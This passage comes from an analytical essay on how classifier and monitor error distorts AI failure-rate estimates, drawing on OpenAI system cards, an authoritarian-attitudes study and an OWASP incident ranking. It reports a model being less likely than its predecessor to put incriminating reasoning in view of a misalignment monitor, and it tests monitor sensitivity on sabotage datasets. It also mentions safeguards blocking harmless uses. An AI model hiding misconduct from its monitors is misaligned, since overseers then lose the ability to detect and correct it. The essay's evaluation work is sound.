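OpenAI now also estimates failure rates on realistic conversations before it releases a model. For the *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), it took users' conversations with GPT-5.2 Thinking, removed identifying details, and had the new model replace the last reply in each. A program labelled the replacements. OpenAI estimated that 99.9534% of GPT-5.4's outputs would not violate its harassment policy, so 466 in a million would.

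The four decimal places are little evidence of accuracy without the labeller's error rates, which are not given with the estimate. A false-positive rate of 0.0233%, or one in about 4,300, would make half of the flags false. Reviewers could discover this by reading a few hundred flagged replies, but finding missed violations takes far more work. If they read 10,000 unflagged replies and found no violations, up to 0.03% of unflagged replies could still be violations, which is more than half of the reported rate.

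OpenAI uses these estimates mainly to check for large increases in bad behaviour, which doesn't require them to be as accurate. But if half of the 0.0466% were false flags and true violations tripled, the flagged share would only double.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) gives a corresponding harassment estimate of 0.056%, this time based on conversations with GPT-5.4. This is a fifth higher than the earlier estimate, but the difference is only 94 outputs in a million, and a tiny change in the labeller's specificity or in the conversations could account for it. OpenAI's later *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that scores from different cards are generally not comparable because the company's policies, graders and datasets change.

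For the GPT-5.5 card, OpenAI also checked its method by estimating GPT-5.4's rates twice, once from the replies users had received and once from resampled replies to similar conversations. The results differed, and OpenAI acknowledges that its estimates sometimes have significant biases. This check can find errors that resampling introduces, but not mistakes that the labeller makes in the same way on both sets of replies.

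OpenAI applied the same idea to its own staff's use of coding agents. It took partly completed coding sessions and had GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 each continue them from the same point. A simulator supplied the results of commands that relied on outside systems. Another model, shown a real session and a simulated one, correctly identified the real one 52.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

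A monitor then rated any misalignment in the last turn from 0 to 4. GPT-5.5 was slightly more misaligned than GPT-5.4 in several categories, but almost all of this was low severity. The rate of severity 3 was 0.01% for both models, and the monitor never gave a 4. Because of rounding, one model's unrounded severity-3 rate could be nearly three times the other's. A false-positive rate of one in 10,000 would account for every severity-3 flag.

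The Astra card describes a larger simulation, with more than 54,000 internal tasks for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Astra received roughly half as many flags for higher-severity misalignment as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. If the monitor's error rates were the same on both models, the number of real failures fell by at least half. For example, if a quarter of Sol's flags were false, failures fell by about two-thirds.

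The monitor may have missed a larger share of Astra's failures, though, since OpenAI found that Astra is less likely than Sol to include incriminating information in its written reasoning. If the monitor caught only three-quarters as large a share of Astra's failures as of Sol's, and raised no false flags, half as many flags would mean two-thirds as many failures. Chance could also explain the gap if there were few flags. A fall from 200 flags to 100 would be far beyond chance, but if one model had ten flags and the other had five, a gap at least that large would arise about 30% of the time between equally misaligned models.

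False-positive figures for classifiers that block requests have a different purpose. Anthropic reports that its safeguards for Claude Fable 5.1 produce fewer false positives than those for Fable 5 did at launch, but still block some harmless uses because the company wanted a wider safety margin. That margin may be sensible for preventing misuse, but it makes the number of blocked requests a poor estimate of how common misuse is.

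### Two analyses that correct their counts

Some researchers already correct their results for classifier error. *AuAu* (Einwiller, Klabunde and Lemmerich, 2026) measured how often 17 language models express authoritarian attitudes, such as unquestioning acceptance of authority. In one part, the models discussed statements from psychological questionnaires, and a response counted as authoritarian only if all three judge models agreed. This rule had a false-positive rate of 3% but a sensitivity of only 38%. In another part, the models answered 1,000 realistic writing requests about political issues. A single judge, trained for the task, had a sensitivity of 58% and a false-positive rate that rounds to zero.

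The researchers corrected both sets of results with the Rogan–Gladen estimator. They calculated intervals with a bootstrap that resampled the models' responses and the labelled data together. The raw shares below are approximate because they were calculated backwards from the corrected rates and the rounded error rates.

| Result | Raw flagged share | Corrected rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
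| DeepSeek V3.2, questionnaires | 9% | 16.7% | 7.4% to 35.7% |
| GigaChat 20B, questionnaires | 31% | 79.0% | 51.6% to 100% |
| Highest rate on realistic requests | 4.5% | 7.7% | 4.8% to 14.1% |

The correction is large because the judges miss so many authoritarian responses. On the questionnaires, J is only 0.35, so dividing by it almost triples any error. If the judges' sensitivity were 30% instead of 38%, GigaChat's corrected rate would exceed 100%.

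The researchers' main finding is that models expressed authoritarian attitudes much less often in response to realistic requests than on the questionnaires, and this holds with or without the correction. The lowest corrected rate on the questionnaires was 15.1%, about twice the highest corrected rate on realistic requests. The corresponding raw shares were about 8.3% and 4.5%. The correction can't change how the models rank on either the questionnaires or the realistic requests, because it uses the same error rates for all of them.

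*Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (Lambros and Wilson, 2026) corrected counts of reported incidents rather than counts of model outputs. OWASP, a software security organisation, publishes a ranking of the main risks in applications built on language models. Lambros and Wilson used three language models to sort 6,639 public incident reports into 20 candidate risks, then compared the resulting ranking with a vote by security experts. The counts cover incidents that people reported to public databases, so they cannot show how often any model fails.

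Precision ranged from 93% for prompt injection, where an attacker slips instructions into a model's input, to 13% for weaknesses in the databases that models search. A Bayesian model adjusted each count for precision and sensitivity. Low precision by itself lowers a count, although Lambros and Wilson write that categories with low precision receive large upward corrections. If 100 reports carry a label with 13% precision, 13 of them are labeled correctly. The corrected count exceeds 100 only if the classifier's sensitivity is below 13%.

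Assumptions about sensitivity can therefore dominate the result. Of the 6,639 reports, 342 came from a database of AI-related harms. For 16 of the 20 risks, Lambros and Wilson had not measured sensitivity on this source, so they used a prior with an average of about 1%. They had not measured precision there either, and used a prior with an average of 50%. At those averages, ten labelled reports are counted as five genuine ones and then scaled up to 500 incidents, a fiftyfold increase that uses no data on the classifier's errors.

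The model carries this uncertainty into the ranking, where many risks have intervals spanning ten or more positions. Prompt injection ranked first in the expert vote but twelfth by incidents, with a 90% interval from fourth to eighteenth. The two rankings agreed only weakly, and chance could explain that agreement. The blended ranking gives the incident data a weight of only a quarter.

The classifier used for the incident ranking never labelled a report "out of scope", although a human reviewer put about 38% of a labelled sample in that category. Its sensitivity for that category is zero, so correcting for sensitivity cannot recover the reports it missed.

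### Whether the error rates stay the same

OpenAI's system cards include cases where a classifier's errors probably differed between models. On a deliberately difficult set of prompts about hate, the grader rated 94.3% of GPT-5.4's outputs safe and 86.8% of GPT-5.5's, so the unsafe share appeared to more than double, from 5.7% to 13.2%. OpenAI found that requests to translate hateful text had caused GPT-5.5's low score. Such translations do not violate its policies, so the grader had been flagging acceptable responses.

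In the deception estimates for the same model, invented facts appeared to become more common. OpenAI suspects that removing identifying details from the conversations caused false positives, and that these may have affected GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 differently. Correcting for this would require labeled outputs from each model.

Sensitivity can also vary widely between types of failure. OpenAI's internal monitor caught 100% of the failures in the OAI-repo-sabotage test set and 99.1% in BashArena. On 63 real transcripts that staff considered borderline severity 3, it rated them 3 or higher only 69% of the time. OpenAI also removed categories of misalignment from the monitor's instructions, to imitate failures nobody had anticipated. The monitor still rated 95% of the severity-3 cases at 2 or higher, but rated fewer than half at 3.

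Assuming no false flags, correction would raise a severity-3 rate of 0.01% to about 0.014% if real failures resembled the borderline cases, and to more than 0.02% if they resembled the unanticipated ones. Readers can make this calculation because OpenAI reported the sensitivity for each type of case.

### How many labels there are, and how good they are

On real transcripts, the monitor did best when the failures were clear. OpenAI ran it ten times on each of 21 transcripts that staff had labelled severity 3, and it rated them 3 or higher in 97.6% of runs (about 205 of 210). If the runs were independent, the 95% interval would be about 94.5% to 99.2%. But repeated runs on the same 21 transcripts cannot show how the monitor would handle others. Even if it had caught all 21 every time, an interval based on 21 transcripts would start at 84%.

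OpenAI notes that its reviewers mainly read transcripts that the monitor has already rated 3 or 4. If they found the 21 transcripts this way, the monitor or an earlier version of it had already caught every one, and the 97.6% would measure how consistent the monitor is rather than what share of failures it catches.

The AuAu judge for realistic requests has few labelled non-failures. The researchers trained it on four-fifths of 296 labelled responses, leaving about 59 for testing. Most of the 296 came from responses that a preliminary model had classified as authoritarian, so the researchers reweighted the results to match ordinary responses. Only about 16 of the test responses would have come from the group classified as non-authoritarian, and after reweighting these largely determine the false-positive rate. If the judge flagged none of the 16, its false-positive rate in that group could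 still be as high as 17%, and the bootstrap would not show this uncertainty.

The models' results set a much tighter limit on the false-positive rate. One model had a corrected rate of 0.5%, which implies about three flags in 1,000 responses. Even if all three were false, the false-positive rate on that model is unlikely to be above 0.9%. If the same limit holds for every model, the highest corrected rate could fall from 7.7% to no lower than about 6.2%. Evaluators can make the same check if their classifier rarely flags at least one model and has a similar false-positive rate across models.

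More labels would not help if the labels were wrong. For the GPT-5 system card, OpenAI used a language model with web access to find factual errors, and its verdicts matched those of human reviewers 75% of the time. When they disagreed, OpenAI found that the model tended to correctly identify more factual errors than the reviewers did. Treating the human labels as the truth when correcting the error rate would therefore have counted many real errors as false positives and made the estimate too low.

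Einwiller and colleagues had a related difficulty labeling responses as authoritarian, a less clear-cut concept. In a pilot, their two annotators agreed only slightly more than chance would predict, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.23 to 0.37, where 1 is perfect agreement. They discussed the conflicts and raised the threshold for the label. That probably made the labels more consistent, but it also changed what the final percentage measures.

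In the OWASP analysis, one reviewer labelled all 1,200 incidents in the reference set twice, before and after seeing the language models' votes. The first labels disagreed with the models' consensus on about 900 incidents (75%), and the final labels disagreed on 553. The reviewer therefore switched to the consensus label on at least 347 incidents. The reviewer may have corrected real mistakes in some cases and deferred to the models in others. Lambros and Wilson published both sets of labels, so other researchers can check how much the error rates change when they are calculated from the first set.

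### Outputs that are not independent

Published intervals can be too narrow even when the labels are perfect. For the capability tests in the GPT-5 card, OpenAI calculated intervals by resampling the model's attempts at each problem. OpenAI says this method can understate the uncertainty because it leaves out some of the variation between problems. An interval around a failure rate calculated from repeated runs of the same prompts can be too narrow for the same reason.

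Einwiller and colleagues resampled the realistic requests, because these were a sample from a much larger set. For the questionnaires, they kept the statements fixed and resampled only the repeated responses, on the grounds that the statements already cover the concept. Keeping prompts fixed is reasonable if the evaluator only wants to know about those prompts, but wrong if they stand in for everything users might ask.

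If many of the 54,000 coding tasks in the Astra simulation came from the same projects, one unusual project could produce a large share of the flags. A bootstrap would then need to resample whole projects.

### What a report should state

Evaluators often cannot share their transcripts, for instance because the material is commercially sensitive. In that case, NIST suggests publishing the test configurations and the method used to review the transcripts. For a failure rate, readers need the following:

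- The definition of a failure, the population of prompts, the unit (such as a reply or a whole run), and the number of attempts per prompt.
- The number of outputs and the number flagged, before any correction.
- The classifier's sensitivity and specificity for each model or condition, with the counts behind them. For the GPT-5 card, four numbers would have been enough to calculate both on the test dataset: true flags, false flags, misses and correct passes.
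- How the evaluator chose the outputs for people to label, including the chance of selection in each group, and whether reviewers saw the classifier's verdict first.
- The corrected rate, the method, and an interval that allows for uncertainty in the error rates and for related outputs.
- Any change to the classifier, its instructions or the prompts since the last published figure.
- The kinds of failure that the classifier or the reviewers would probably miss, and how far the rate would move if those were common.
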